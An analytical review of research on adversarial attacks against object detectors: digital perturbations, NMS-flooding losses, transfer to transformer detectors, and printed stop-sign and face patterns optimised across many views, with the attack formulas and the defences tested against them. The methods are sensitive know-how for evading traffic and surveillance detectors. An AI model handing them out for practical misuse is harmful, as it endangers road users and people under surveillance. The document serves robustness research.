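The choice of source model can matter more than the choice of loss. TOG perturbations computed on the larger SSD model cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37 to 35.98, while those computed on Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD. An attack can also transfer poorly between two implementations of the same architecture. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, computed TOG's disappearance attack on TOG's original YOLO v3 model and lowered its mAP from 78.72 to 17.22. The same attack lowered the mAP of another YOLO v3 implementation only from 75.84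 to 66.87.

### Duplicate removal

Nearly every detector of the time used non-maximum suppression, but it gives an attacker no useful gradient. For example, if it deletes boxes whose IoU with a stronger box is above 0.5, a small change to the pixels that reduces an IoU from 0.70 to 0.69 doesn't change which boxes survive. The gradient of the number of surviving boxes is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the threshold, where the number jumps.

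An attacker needs a differentiable stand-in, a quantity that varies smoothly with the pixels and whose decrease eventually makes suppression fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, compared three. One was the average IoU between pairs of boxes, another combined the area of the boxes with the distance between their centres, and the simplest used area alone:

$$f_3 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

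This version is for a single class with $n$ boxes. The score $c_i$ is the box confidence times the highest class probability, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are the box's width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height. The first term keeps scores high so that the detector doesn't discard the boxes before suppression. The second term shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels with centres 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67. Shrinking both to 30 by 30 around the same centres reduces the IoU to 0.2, and at 20 by 20 they share no area.

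The area loss also takes less time to compute. YOLO v3 produces 10,647 boxes for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, so the pairwise loss could involve up to 57 million pairs. In a test on ten images, the area loss took 1,337 seconds per image and the pairwise loss took 2,376. Wang and colleagues also preferred the area loss because they could reduce it by 70% on seven images, compared with two for the pairwise loss. But a 70% reduction means something different for each loss, so this doesn't show which loss disrupts suppression most effectively.

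On 100 COCO images, the attack increased the number of reported boxes from 812 to 286,469, or from about 8 to nearly 2,900 per image. In the main tests, mAP fell from 45–59 to 0–17.8. Discarding very small boxes hardly helped, and changing the suppression threshold between 0.5 and 0.95 made little difference. However, lower thresholds delete more boxes, and the tests did not cover the settings below 0.5 that a defender would be more likely to try.

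Wang and colleagues expected poor transfer between backbones, so they optimised one perturbation on three one-stage detectors, YOLO v3, SSD and RetinaNet, at the same time. It disrupted all three, but this was a white-box attack on each. They argued that the threat was wider because developers often reuse the same models. Of the 1,696 detection projects they examined on GitHub, 1,561 used one of seven models, and many used the same downloaded weights. They also optimised the pattern over random changes of view and printed it as a poster. Indoors, the largest version worked from up to 1.8 metres away.

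### Current detectors

DETR and its successors use transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part. These detectors learn to assign one box to each object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression, the step that Daedalus attacks.

Winter and colleagues tested four newer digital attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC. One, OSFD, extends the idea of disturbing features. Ding et al. (2024) designed it in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* to weaken the backbone's features on objects and strengthen those around their edges. Phantom Sponges floods non-maximum suppression with extra boxes, as Daedalus does, but uses one perturbation for all images. EBAD mainly changes labels. The table gives the percentage of mAP that each attack removed, with the model used to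 compute the perturbation in brackets.

| Detector and backbone | mAP, unaltered | EBAD (YOLO v3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges (YOLO v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3, Darknet | 75.8 | 74.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet | 79.3 | 72.5% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 17.1% | 77.6% | 99.4% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 12.1% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
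| DETR, ResNet | 80.3 | 53.9% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 4.5% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

Distorting features is the only approach here that transfers strongly to most detectors. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but their figures support this for DINO rather than for transformers in general. DETR lost almost as much accuracy as Faster R-CNN, which has the same ResNet backbone. Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, lost 77.6% despite its transformer backbone. DINO was most vulnerable to perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller version of DINO's backbone. DINO also had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of size, training and design.

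Phantom Sponges reduced DETR's accuracy about as much as YOLO v3's, although DETR has no suppression step to overload, so the lost accuracy must have at least one other cause. mAP is also a poor measure of this attack, which aims to slow the detector while leaving the real detections in place. For OSFD, mAP overstates the damage. With perturbations from Faster R-CNN, DETR's mAP fell to about 5, yet DETR still found and correctly labelled about 29% of the objects. The benchmark includes no pure disappearance attack because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code.

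DINO's resistance to transferred perturbations doesn't protect it from an attacker who has access to the model. Yahn and colleagues computed their AFOG attack directly on twelve transformer-based detectors. AFOG learns which pixels to change most while it optimises the perturbation. It reduced the mAP of DINO with the Swin-L backbone on COCO from 56.8 to 7.3. A disappearance version, which treats the image as empty much as TOG does, reduced it to 2.4. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that even basic gradient attacks can break DETR models, but that the perturbations show only limited transfer to Faster R-CNN.

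These white-box results can depend on the exact size of the image. When Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR, mAP fell to 13.23 at the size the attack used but recovered to 66.56 after they resized the altered images to their original dimensions.

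## Printed stop signs that detectors still recognised

All the attacks described so far altered image files. In 2017 Lu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois ran two studies of whether printed attacks could fool a detector, and both found that they did not. In July they printed adversarial stop signs, and in October they re-tested signs that another group had made to fool classifiers. Neither study tested a pattern optimised against a detector over many views, so the results rule out less than the July paper's title suggested.

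### Attacks computed on single images

For the July study, the group altered pictures of stop signs with three attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack. They attacked both a classifier and YOLO.

To attack YOLO, the group treated its whole output as one long vector and changed the pixels to move this vector towards a target with values near zero. An output near zero contains no confident box, so the detector should report nothing. But only two of the 85 numbers that describe each box in YOLO v2's format determine whether the detector reports a stop sign there: the box confidence and the stop-sign probability. The group acknowledged that much of their optimisation went into changing the other numbers, which probably weakened the attack. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues avoided this problem by using the highest stop-sign probability in any box as their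 loss.

They then cropped the signs out of the altered pictures, printed them, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on the photographs. The perturbations were much larger than was usual at the time, because smaller ones had even less effect when printed. YOLO's detection rates for the iterative attack were as follows.

| Distance | Clean prints | Prints with the iterative attack |
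|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% |

At half a metre, the attack removed more than half of the detections, so part of its effect survived printing. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, but YOLO was already missing 72% of the clean prints. Tripling the distance shrinks a sign to a ninth of its area in the picture, and YOLO is poor at finding small signs, even unaltered ones. The signs it still found at 1.5 metres were presumably the easiest to detect and so the hardest to hide. The 1.5-metre results are therefore not evidence of how the attack would do on a sign that YOLO normally detects well from a distance.

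The group also reported destruction rates, a measure that Kurakin and colleagues had introduced for printed attacks on a classifier. It is the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after some transformation, such as printing and photographing:

$$d = \frac{\text{images that fool the model before the transformation but not after it}}{\text{images that fool the model before the transformation}}$$

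The destruction rate counts only images that the model recognised before the attack. If 100 altered images fool the model and it recognises 40 of them again once they have been printed and photographed, the rate is 40%. In Kurakin and colleagues' photographs of randomly chosen images, with changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, the rate was 12.5% for the one-step attack, 40.4% for the iterative attack and 72.2% for the version that aims at the least likely label. They suggest that the iterative attacks make finer changes, which a printer and a camera destroy more easily.

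When applied to detectors, this formula doesn't account for whether the model still recognises the unaltered image after the same transformation, so a sign that YOLO misses only because it is far away would count as a perturbation that survived. Comparing attacked prints with clean prints at the same distance avoids this problem. YOLO found the attacked signs 45% as often as the clean ones at 0.5 metres and 96% as often at 1.5 metres, which agrees with the group's conclusion that destruction rates were mostly high and rose with distance.

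They also tested the signs on the road, fixing each print in turn to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. They ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO had to be closer to detect the prints, clean or altered, than to detect a real sign, probably because the prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others, and the group attributed even this to low resolution and ordinary error. In a separate laboratory test, YOLO labelled an altered poster as a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres, but it recognised the clean poster correctly.

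They argued from this that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames, so that two wrong frames among many correct ones would do no harm. A vote protects against a perturbation that works only at one distance or angle, but not against one that works in most frames. The group had not tested whether a perturbation of this kind was possible, because they had computed each perturbation for a single picture without optimising it for changes of distance or angle.

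### The reply about scale

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on the website of the AI company OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. In his example, a classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". The classifier, Inception v3, usually takes pictures 299 pixels wide, and at that size the enlargement adds about 0.6 pixels to the width.

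An attacker who prepares for this fragility can overcome it. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, compared three ways of making Inception v3 label a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An attack computed at the original size worked only at that size. An attack computed at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times the original size worked at those sizes but failed in between. The third method, expectation over transformation, drew zoom levels at random from the whole range during the optimisation, and the resulting picture fooled the classifier throughout that range.

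In another experiment they applied random rotation, shifts, noise and brightness changes to the pictures, and the classifier mislabelled every transformed picture they showed. They also printed the pictures and filmed them with a phone from several distances and angles. The attack worked in this test too, although they gave no success rate for it.

Making the image more robust also made the changes easier to see. Lu and colleagues remarked in October that the cat image made to withstand zooming had slightly blurred fur, which most people would not notice, but that the version made to withstand rotation as well had artefacts obvious enough to make anyone suspect tampering.

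### Signs made for a classifier

A second challenge came from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which used real road signs. The researchers computed perturbations from photographs of a sign at various distances and angles. They printed some as posters that covered the whole sign and looked like a faded stop sign, and cut out others as stickers, shaped either as the words "LOVE HATE" or as plain black and white rectangles.

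They tested the signs on two small classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN sorts American road signs into 17 classes and classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN has 43 classes, mostly of German signs. Both take images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The stationary test used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they started recording about 250 feet away, drove towards the sign at no more than 20 miles an hour and used every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures classified as the speed limit that the attackers had chosen.

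| Stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers, letters | LISA-CNN | 67% | not tested |
| Stickers, rectangles | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, rectangles | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised an unaltered stop sign in every frame of the drive-by test, so neither distance nor motion explains the errors. Before classifying each frame, the experimenters cropped it to the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifier never had to find the sign. The results were therefore a less direct answer to the July study than they seemed, even though the test used real signs and a moving car.

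Lu and colleagues therefore ran two detectors, standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN trained on the COCO images, on the same material: the stationary photographs printed in the paper, the videos on the project's website, and then full-resolution copies that the other group gave them on request. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the posters and the stickers about as well as real signs. Faster R-CNN was more accurate and found even small, distant signs in the full-resolution recordings, while YOLO stopped detecting the sign earlier as it got smaller in the frame.

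Lu and colleagues published no detection rates for this comparison. They considered the effect too strong to need a significance test and posted the annotated videos instead. There is little reason to doubt the result, but it concerns whether the patterns transfer from one model to another. The other group had computed them on tiny classifiers with a few convolutional layers, not on YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Even in image files, the perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on one Faster R-CNN backbone barely affected another. A pattern computed on a small classifier would be expected to fail on a large detector that sees it through a camera.

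The label sets also differ. LISA-CNN has 17 labels, all for road signs, so a few rectangles may be enough to change its output from a stop sign to a speed limit. A detector trained on COCO separates stop signs from buses, dogs and empty background, which is a much coarser distinction. COCO has no speed-limit class, so the detector could not have made the intended error at all.

The objection still applies to some recent work. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) digitally adds black or white stickers to signs in Street View images and reports wrong labels with up to 90% confidence, but the model it attacks is again LISA-CNN.

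### Why a detector might be harder to fool

In the October paper, Lu and colleagues also argue that detectors should be expected to resist attacks. They treat the crop, the resizing and the classifier together as a stand-in for a detector, and give several reasons why it is a poor one.

Cropping and resizing remove scale and slant. A sign 64 pixels wide and a sign 256 pixels wide both become 32 pixels wide after a tight crop and a resize. A flat sign at 60 degrees appears half as wide as it is tall, but regains its normal proportions if the software stretches the crop back to a square. The classifier then receives nearly the same picture from every distance and angle, so its errors are weak evidence of whether the pattern withstands a change of view. This was an inference, because the other group had not described how they cropped, and their own observations suggest that it was only partly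 right. When they photographed the sign from a steep angle, the stickers came out too narrow after resizing and the white areas mixed with neighbouring colours, so they enlarged the stickers by hand. Both classifiers also went back to reading "stop" within about 5 feet of the sign, so distance still mattered after the crop.

**The classifier's input is small.** It has only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker may need to change fewer of them. Lu and colleagues point out that each grid cell of the original YOLO covers 64 by 64. This is the weakest of their reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that small changes add up over many inputs, and if so, a larger picture helps the attacker. A YOLO v2 cell also covers just 32 by 32 pixels, although in both versions each prediction uses features from a much wider area.

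Detectors draw inexact boxes. Lu and colleagues regard this as a lasting problem, because a detector that considers more candidate boxes to fit the object closely will also produce more false alarms. In a 32-pixel crop, a box that is off by a tenth of its width shifts the pattern by about three pixels, which could matter a good deal for a narrow sticker. But an attacker can allow for such shifts by including them in the optimisation, as Athalye and Sutskever had done with their cat.

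Context helps the detector because YOLO uses pixels outside the box to decide where an object is and what it is, and someone who alters only the sign can't control the rest of the street. Lu and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how much this information helps. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), who made the classifier signs, also wrote that context helps. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, published that December, they said detectors are harder to fool because they can use context such as the object's position in the scene.

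For these reasons, a pattern on a real sign would have to work at every scale and viewing angle, in every position within the box and in every light. Lu and colleagues thought it more likely that someone would find a pattern that fools a detector occasionally, under the right conditions, which they considered much less of a nuisance. Their argument establishes that the attacker's problem is harder, but not how much harder. An attacker who optimises against the detector itself also has far more information to use than one who reuses a pattern made to fool a classifier.

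### Errors that line up across views

Lu and colleagues had a further reason for doubt. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of images that look ordinary but that the network mislabels. Ordinary images must rarely fall in $\mathcal{A}$, or the network would do badly on test images. Yet a gradient attack finds a member of $\mathcal{A}$ close to almost any picture. The set must therefore be thin but spread everywhere, like narrow tubes running through the space of all images.

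When a camera moves around a sign with a fixed pattern on it, two angles and a distance describe the view, and every combination gives a different image. These images form a three-dimensional surface in the space of images. The pattern always fools the network only if the entire surface lies inside $\mathcal{A}$, and there is no obvious reason why a network's errors should line up so closely with the geometry of viewing a sign.

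One possible explanation is that the network learned from objects seen from many sides, so its errors carry over between views just as its correct answers do. Lu and colleagues found this hard to believe without strong evidence, since it would mean that the network generalises better across views than across labels. They preferred a simpler explanation, that the tight crop had removed most of the variation, so the result needed no special explanation.

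That explanation doesn't work for the cat, because nothing cropped the picture to undo the zoom before Inception v3 classified it. In the test with five fixed sizes, a picture that fooled the classifier at twice and three times its size could fail at two and a half. Pictures fooled the classifier consistently only once the optimisation sampled the sizes in between. So the consistency seems to come from the attacker's search rather than from any order in the network's errors. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and although Athalye and Sutskever changed only those in the box around the cat, that leaves an enormous number of candidate patterns. The attacker needs only one that works as the view changes, even if almost all the others fail from most views.

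This answers the question for classifiers but leaves it open for detectors. The cat picture was tested on a network that returns one label, and the network didn't have to locate the cat within a larger scene. The picture was also only enlarged, from full size to five times larger, whereas a road sign is difficult because it starts out tiny. Its apparent size grows by a factor of about 50 as the camera moves from 250 feet away to 5 feet. A later version of Athalye and Sutskever's paper added solid objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many angles. But in the simulation used to design the turtle, the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units, a factor of 1.2.

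### What the group claimed

Lu and colleagues were cautious in the text of both papers. In July they concluded that existing methods fool a stop-sign detector only in carefully chosen situations, and that carmakers "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. They left open whether somebody could construct a pattern that works from most views. But the title of that paper tells readers, without reservation, not to worry about adversarial examples for object detection in autonomous vehicles. A few hundred photographs and drives with unoptimised prints could not support that broad claim, and Athalye set out to challenge it.

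The October paper's title includes the word "currently", and the paper states that detectors are not necessarily immune. It claims that, at the time of writing, there was no evidence that anyone could build a physical object that fools a detector. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, describe the result more narrowly, as showing that detectors are not fooled by the particular signs made to fool classifiers. The experiment supports this narrower claim best, and later attacks do not contradict it.

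The broader claim about missing evidence was out of date within about two months. By the end of December, three of the four researchers who made it had reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that printed stop signs fooled Faster R-CNN in some recordings. Evtimov and colleagues had also used new stickers to stop YOLO from detecting a real stop sign.

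## Stop signs and faces optimised against a detector over many views

In December 2017, Lu and colleagues reported that they could fool a detector after all. In their July tests, they had computed a separate perturbation for each picture. This time they looked for a single pattern that would make Faster R-CNN miss a stop sign in every frame of many videos, and they tried the same with a face. They also printed the stop signs and drove past them. The attack worked very well in image files, but how well the printed signs worked depends on the comparison used.

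### One texture for every frame

The method treats the face of the sign as a flat texture $T$ whose appearance changes between frames only because the viewpoint and the light change. Lu and colleagues marked the eight corners of the sign in each frame by hand and matched them to the corners of the texture. From these pairs they calculated a mapping $M_i$ that places the texture in frame $i$ with the right position, size and slant. They also scaled the perturbation according to the sign's average brightness in each frame, so the pattern is fainter on a sign in shade.

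The attack pastes the same texture into all $N$ training frames, runs Faster R-CNN on each, and lowers the average score:

$$\Phi(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(T)$$

Here $s_i(T)$ is the stop-sign score in frame $i$ with the texture pasted in. When the detector proposes several stop-sign boxes in one frame, the attacker has to combine their scores into one number. The group tried the highest score and the mean, and the mean worked slightly better.

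The software first computes the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels of that frame. It then maps the gradient back to the texture through the inverse of $M_i$, discards whatever falls outside the sign, and averages the results over all the frames. Fine detail is lost in this mapping. Suppose, for illustration, that the texture is 400 pixels wide and the sign is 40 pixels wide in a distant frame and 200 in a near one. One pixel of the distant frame then covers about 10 by 10 pixels of the texture and can only push them all in the same direction, while one pixel of the near frame covers 2 by 2. Lu and colleagues suspected that this loss slowed the optimisation but might also make the patterns more robust, which seems plausible, since a distant camera can't see the fine detail.

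Each step then changes the colour values of the texture by one level out of 255:

$$T^{(n+1)} = T^{(n)} - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_T \Phi(T^{(n)})\big)$$

The published formula has a plus where this one has a minus. The plus is almost certainly an error, because it would raise the stop-sign score. The optimisation usually took hundreds or thousands of steps. Larger steps along the unsigned gradient often stalled. The group attributed this to the lost detail and to the shape of the network's output. A network of this type is linear only within small regions of image space, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide further away.

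To keep the sign looking normal, they also tried adding a penalty on the distance from the original texture $T^{(0)}$:

$$\Phi(T) + \lambda\,\big\lVert T - T^{(0)} \big\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ should keep the texture closer to that of an ordinary stop sign. In practice, the penalty changed how the pattern looked but did not make it small.

The averaging resembles expectation over transformation, but the views come from real video instead of random simulation, so they include the blur and lighting of an actual camera. However, someone has to film the views and mark them by hand, which limits how many are available. This attack used at most 60 to compute a pattern.

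### Results in image files

Lu and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN by making tiny changes to a single picture of a stop sign. When they altered the whole picture, the detector no longer found the sign, and when they altered only the sign, it reported a vase. They considered this of no practical significance because such a perturbation only has to work on one picture.

For the harder task they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five varied frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to compute the patterns, five to decide when to stop optimising, and five for the final test. Faster R-CNN found the unaltered sign in all 110 frames.

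They made three patterns. The "unpenalised" pattern had no distance penalty, and the optimisation stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. The "penalised" pattern had the same stopping rule but included the penalty. The "extreme" pattern also included the penalty, but the optimisation ran for a large fixed number of steps and changed the sign much more. The table shows how often each detector still found the stop sign.

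| Pattern | Faster R-CNN, all frames | Faster R-CNN, test frames only | YOLO, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 1 of 110 | 0 of 25 | 85 of 110 |
| Penalised | 10 of 110 | 1 of 25 | 73 of 110 |
| Extreme | 1 of 40 | 0 of 12 | 27 of 40 |

The totals include the frames that the group used to compute the patterns, which could overstate the attack's success, but the test frames alone give the same result. A pattern can therefore fool Faster R-CNN at distances and angles it was not computed for, at least in image files. The counts combine missed signs with mislabelled ones. In one test sequence, the detector missed the sign in some frames and labelled it a kite in others.

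Transfer to YOLO was much weaker. Lu and colleagues write that the altered videos fool it about half the time, but by their counts YOLO missed the sign in 23% to 34% of the frames, depending on the pattern. Most misses occurred in front of trees, where YOLO found the unpenalised sign in 27 of 45 frames and the penalised sign in 14 of 45. Against the sky, it found them in 58 and 59 of 65 frames, respectively. They published no figures for YOLO on the unaltered frames, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. Perturbations computed for a single picture did not fool YOLO at all.

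### The same attack on a face

The group fitted a 3D face model to every frame, because a face isn't flat and can't be matched between frames by eight corners, as a stop sign can. Tracking software marked landmarks on the face, and a fitting step adjusted the model's shape, expression and pose until its landmarks lined up with them. Each pixel of the face then corresponded to a point on the model's surface, so the software could merge the gradients from different frames on that surface and carry the result back to each frame.

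Lu and colleagues used 20 frames from each of five videos of a still face, filmed from different distances and angles. They computed the perturbation from three of the videos and used one for validation and one for testing. They attacked a version of Faster R-CNN trained to find faces. They thought it detected faces too readily, so they raised its score threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, which also makes a face easier to hide. The table shows how often the detector still found the face.

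| Perturbation | Training frames | Validation frames | Test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Medium | 7 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Large | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The small perturbation hid the face in every training frame but failed in most of the test frames, so it had adapted to those 60 pictures rather than to the face in general. Only a large perturbation worked on new views. The evidence is limited because all the test frames come from one video, and the group never printed a face pattern, though it believed its conclusions about printed signs would also apply to faces.

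An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every picture can make far smaller changes, because each one has to work in only one picture. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a generator network to make hardly visible changes to individual photographs. At a threshold of 0.7, their Faster R-CNN face detector found 597 of 600 faces in the original photographs and 3 of 600 in the altered ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it still found only 8 in the altered photographs.

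### Printed signs and a real sign nearby

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed the patterns, cut out the signs and stuck them onto a real stop sign 30 inches across. They drove past and filmed a darker and a brighter version of each pattern, against both trees and sky. The control was an unaltered stop sign nearby, but it was only 20 inches across, so at the same distance it covered less than half as much of the picture as the printed sign.

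When all the frames are pooled, only the extreme pattern clearly reduced detection. Faster R-CNN found the unpenalised sign in 121 of 185 frames (65%), more often than the real sign, which it found in 109 of 187 (58%). It found the penalised sign in 86 of 201 frames (43%), slightly less often than the real sign at 77 of 159 (48%). With the extreme pattern, it found the attacked sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and the real sign in 151 of 205 (74%). The group also concluded that the less extreme patterns fooled the detector only occasionally.

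But the totals combine two very different sets of recordings, and splitting them by background changes the result.

| Pattern | Background | Printed sign found | Real sign found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | Trees | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) |
| Unpenalised | Sky | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Penalised | Trees | 26 of 79 (33%) | 34 of 37 (92%) |
| Penalised | Sky | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
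| Extreme | Trees | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) |
| Extreme | Sky | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

(The two rows for the unpenalised sign add up to 120 detections, one fewer than the published total.)

With trees in the background, the detector found the real sign, which served as the control, in nearly every frame, and all three patterns lowered the detection rate. The unpenalised pattern lowered the rate only at a distance. Faster R-CNN found it in 12 of 34 far frames, compared with 33 of 34 for the real sign, but in 46 of 47 frames at medium and near range. The extreme pattern also worked at closer range. The detector found it in none of the 34 far frames, 5 of 25 medium frames and 8 of 18 near frames, while it found the real sign in all 43 medium and near frames. The group reported no control figures for the darker version of the penalised pattern. The detector found the brighter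 version in 16 of 37 frames, compared with 34 of 37 for the real sign.

Faster R-CNN mostly missed the control, a real stop sign, against the sky. It found the sign in only 4 of 143 frames at far and medium range in the recordings with the unpenalised and penalised patterns, so these recordings provide little evidence about the patterns. The control's smaller size probably contributed to the misses but can't fully explain them, because the detector easily found a sign of that size in front of trees. A difference in light may be another reason.

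One sky recording did have a working control, as Faster R-CNN found the real sign in 60 of 67 frames. It found the darker version of the extreme pattern in 43 of 67, a much smaller reduction than against trees. At close range against the sky, the extreme pattern failed almost completely, with the detector finding it in 48 of 51 frames across both versions.

So the attack was more effective in front of trees than the totals suggest, and its effect against the sky is largely unknown. A few months later, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) pointed out a weakness in the tree scenes in *ShapeShifter*, objecting that the perturbation was very large and that its texture contrasted so poorly with the background that even a person would have trouble seeing the sign. Lu and colleagues had themselves suggested that low contrast with the tree might explain their best sequence.

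The real sign keeps its normal colours and lettering, so comparing it with the adversarial sign can't show how much of the effect came from the optimisation and how much from covering up most of what makes a stop sign recognisable. A better control would have been a printed sign with an equally large but unoptimised change, such as the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, as Xie and colleagues had done with their digital perturbations.

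YOLO detected the printed signs more often than Faster R-CNN did. It found the unpenalised sign in 154 of 185 frames, the penalised sign in 129 of 201 and the extreme sign in 105 of 209. The group again gave no figures for YOLO on the real sign. They also fitted a regression to the combined digital and physical results. The choice of detector mattered most, followed by whether the attack was digital or printed, and then by distance, since it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

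The attack worked much less well on printed signs than in image files. Faster R-CNN found the unpenalised sign in fewer than 1% of the frames when software pasted it in, but in 65% when a camera filmed the printed sign. Lu and colleagues suspected the camera sensor, the viewing conditions, printing errors and lighting. The stopping rule may also have mattered. For the two weaker patterns, optimisation ended as soon as 90% of the validation frames fooled the detector, so many detection scores may have been only just below the threshold, where a slightly wrong colour could make the sign detectable again. Optimisation of the extreme pattern continued long after that point. According to the published counts, that pattern was also computed from only 28 frames, compared with 60 for the others, so a wider range of views can't explain why it did better on the road.

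### Patterns on part of the object

It is impractical for an attacker to replace the whole surface of a stop sign or wear a full mask, so Lu and colleagues tried to confine the pattern to one region, like a sticker on the sign or on a forehead. They ran a very large number of optimisation steps and allowed extreme changes. In image files, the pattern sometimes hid distant stop signs but not those at medium or near range, and it never hid the face.

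These failures came more from the method used than from any general limit. In the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that stickers on a real stop sign fooled YOLO.

Fooling face detectors took longer. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes them as harder targets than other detectors because their training covers many scales, down to faces of about 6 by 6 pixels. That year, Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues still defeated MTCNN, a widely used face detector, with black-and-white prints on a medical mask or directly on the face (*Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, 2019). More recently, Ma, Jiang and colleagues hid faces from phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera with printed patches on the cheeks (*Got My “Invisibility”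 Patch*, 2025). The same devices still detected the faces when the volunteers wore random patches, the kind of control that the stop-sign test lacked.

### Smoothing the image

An earlier study of classifiers had found that simple image processing removes many adversarial perturbations. Lu and colleagues tried two such methods that they considered fast enough for video. One shrinks the image to half its resolution and then enlarges it again. The other, total variation denoising, removes fine detail by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the attacked sign.

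| Attack | No defence | Halved and enlarged | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures, small changes | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unpenalised, image files | 1 of 110 | 8 of 110 | 8 of 110 |
| Penalised, image files | 10 of 110 | 18 of 110 | 9 of 110 |
| Extreme, image files | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Unpenalised, printed | 121 of 185 | 118 of 185 | 116 of 185 |
| Penalised, printed | 86 of 201 | 84 of 201 | 88 of 201 |
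| Extreme, printed | 78 of 209 | 72 of 209 | 85 of 209 |

Both methods completely undid the small perturbations but did almost nothing against patterns made for many views. Lu and colleagues proposed that the two kinds of perturbation work differently. Tiny changes add up across many pixels, and slight disturbances destroy their combined effect. An obvious pattern affects the detector as an ordinary object's visible features do, and these survive blurring.

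A simpler explanation, with only one mechanism, is that the training frames already showed the sign at many sizes, and a distant sign is in effect a shrunken near one. A pattern that depended on fine detail would have failed in the distant frames, so the optimisation had already selected patterns that survive a loss of resolution. The paper doesn't directly test either explanation.

Small perturbations sometimes survive simple processing. When Bose and Aarabi saved their altered face pictures as JPEGs at 75% quality, the share of faces detected rose only from 0.5% to 5%, although very strong compression restored most detections. Ten stop-sign pictures are therefore too few to show that simple processing stops small perturbations in general.

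The finding about large patterns has held up better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a more elaborate defence, which limits unusually strong features inside Faster R-CNN. It protected well against patches of the usual size, but the protection disappeared when they made the patches 1.5 times as wide and optimised them against the defended detector.

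### Box prediction as a natural defence

All the patterns that worked across views were large, which Lu and colleagues took as a sign that the box-prediction step "acts as a form of natural defense". The idea came from their October argument about inexact boxes.

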